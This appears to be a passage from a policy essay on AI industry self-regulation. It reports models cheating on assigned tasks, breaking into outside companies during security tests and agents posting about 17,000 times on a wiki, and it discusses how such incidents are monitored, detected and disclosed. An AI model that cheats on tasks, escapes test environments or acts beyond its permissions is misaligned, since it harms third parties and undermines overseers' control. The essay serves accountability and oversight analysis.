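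Independent tests of models avoid some of these problems. The safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on its assigned task in 0.8% of cases, while xAI's Grok 4.7 did so in 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. All three developers had signed the White House accord two months earlier, so outsiders can infer almost nothing from a developer's signature about how often its models cheat. If Gray Swan repeats the same tests on later models, outsiders can see whether the gap closes.

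### Do more incident reports mean worse conduct?

In early August 2026, Meta joined OpenAI and Anthropic in disclosing a break-in by one of its models during a security test. All three belonged to the Frontier Model Forum and had signed the 2023 and 2024 promises, so membership and testing were not enough to prevent such incidents. It is harder to say whether the companies were becoming more careless.

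The number of reports depends on how many incidents happen, what share of them the company finds and what share of those it discloses. If a company has 20 incidents one year and reports 10% of them, the public hears of two. If it has 10 the next year and reports 60%, the public hears of six, so reports triple even though incidents halve.

Some of the incident reports in 2026 exist because companies started looking for incidents. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found the three break-ins it disclosed in July. A later scan of 481 million transcripts brought the total to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

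Other reports show that companies missed or withheld incidents. Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026) says that OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face attack only after it was over and the FBI knew about it. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* says that Meta learned of its own model's break-in from Irregular, its outside testing company. In October, OpenAI disclosed two incidents it rated "critical" that it had not discovered or disclosed for months (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

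In September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). OpenAI had known about the episode but had not considered it a security incident. It then wrote a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour and published six more cases. OpenAI called these an initial set and warned against using them to judge how often models misbehave (Global News, *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*).

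OpenAI was right to warn against that. The jump in reports after July probably owes a lot to better searching, since several of the incidents had happened months before. But the late discoveries are bad news about monitoring, whatever the trend. To find out whether conduct is getting better or worse, outsiders would need other figures:

- **Activity:** how many runs the company searched, counted the same way each time. Anthropic's first review found about two break-ins per 100,000 runs. Its later total works out at one per 120 million transcripts, a rate some 2,500 times lower, mainly because the second search covered so much more.
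- **Detection:** what share of staged escapes the company caught.
- **Discovery:** who found each real incident first, and how long it took.
- **Severity:** how much access the model gained and what damage it did, on a scale that all companies use.
- **Common causes:** whether incidents share a supplier. All four of Anthropic's cases happened in tests built by one outside partner, and Irregular was involved in Meta's case too, so these weren't five independent failures.

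Two separate searches of the same records can also help estimate how many incidents both missed. Suppose a company finds 12 incidents, outside evaluators find 8, and 4 are on both lists. The evaluators found a third of the incidents that the company found. If they also found a third of all incidents, there were about 24. The two lists contain 16 different incidents, so about 8 remain undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, because both searches tend to find the obvious incidents and miss the subtle ones.

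### Who has a say

A regime can reduce harm and still lack legitimacy, meaning a good claim to make rules for the people it affects. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that AI companies alone define safety, judge whether they have achieved it and revise their commitments. Officials and executives also negotiated the 2023 White House commitments without public debate or a vote in Congress.

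The break-ins of 2026 affected organisations that had no say in how the developers ran their tests. Two of the first three that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them. Smaller developers may also have to follow standards they didn't help write, if large customers start to demand them.

Maurer defends private regimes by arguing that consumers act as a "shadow electorate". A company that depends on its brand tries to adopt the rules its customers want, much as a politician tries to anticipate what voters want. StarKist's dolphin-safe policy is an example. Consumers can also exert this pressure across borders, which voters mostly can't.

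The comparison between customers and voters is weak. Customers have influence in proportion to what they spend, so a bank with a $10 million contract counts as much as 50,000 people who each pay $200 a year. People who buy nothing have no influence, though a catastrophe could kill them too. Subscribers can't see whether a developer skipped a test. And some customers want fewer safeguards, as the Defense Department did when it pressed Anthropic to remove restrictions.

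Consumers are a reasonable check on harms they can see and care about, such as a chatbot that gives children dangerous advice, but a poor one on secret training runs. National governments don't fully solve the problem. Congress, for example, answers only to Americans, while an AI accident could hurt people anywhere.

A regime can give outsiders some formal power. The Forest Stewardship Council now divides its members' votes equally among environmental, social and economic groups, and within each group equally between richer and poorer countries. Companies may object, with some justification, that this slows decisions and that campaigners are unelected too, but that isn't a reason to give companies every vote. A practical test of outsiders' influence is whether they have ever changed a rule that the member companies wanted to keep.

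### A test for outsiders

A journalist, customer or legislator could make the following requests of any regime. The table also shows how much the text of the September 2026 accord would help them.

| Evidence to request | What counts as failure | The White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Dated proof that each member keeps each promise, and a record of what it did before joining | After a year, a member still hasn't done what it promised, or no member does anything new | No deadline and no duty to publish proof |
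| The same measurements of members and similar non-members, before and after | Members improved no more than the others | No common measurements, though Amazon and Microsoft could serve as comparisons |
| Results of staged breaches, and a list of real ones with who found each and when | Members miss more than one staged breach in 20, or outsiders are first to find most of the serious real ones | Monitoring, but no staged breaches or public list |
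| Every confirmed violation and what it cost the member | A serious violation cost nothing | No penalties |
| A marked-up copy of every rule change | A member loosened a rule without saying so | No duty to show changes |
| Complaints from outsiders, with the replies | People whom the regime affects can't complain, or get no answer | No complaints procedure |

Marked-up copies are worth requesting even when a company publishes a summary. In one Anthropic revision that Zhu examined, the marked-up text showed all five significant changes, but the written summaries did not clearly identify two of them.

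Members may have good reasons to withhold some evidence, such as details of their security, but they could show it to an independent evaluator. If they refuse even that for a year, outsiders should count the refusal as a failure, because otherwise secrecy would help a company avoid failing.

The accord's text already fails on penalties and complaints. It is too early to say that the signatories' conduct fails too, since they have had only two months and could still supply the other evidence voluntarily. A fair date to first judge their conduct would be September 29, 2027, a year after the signing. Outsiders shouldn't wait much longer, because the yearly audits that Illinois requires start in 2028, and it will then be hard to tell whether a company hired its auditor because of the accord or because of the law.
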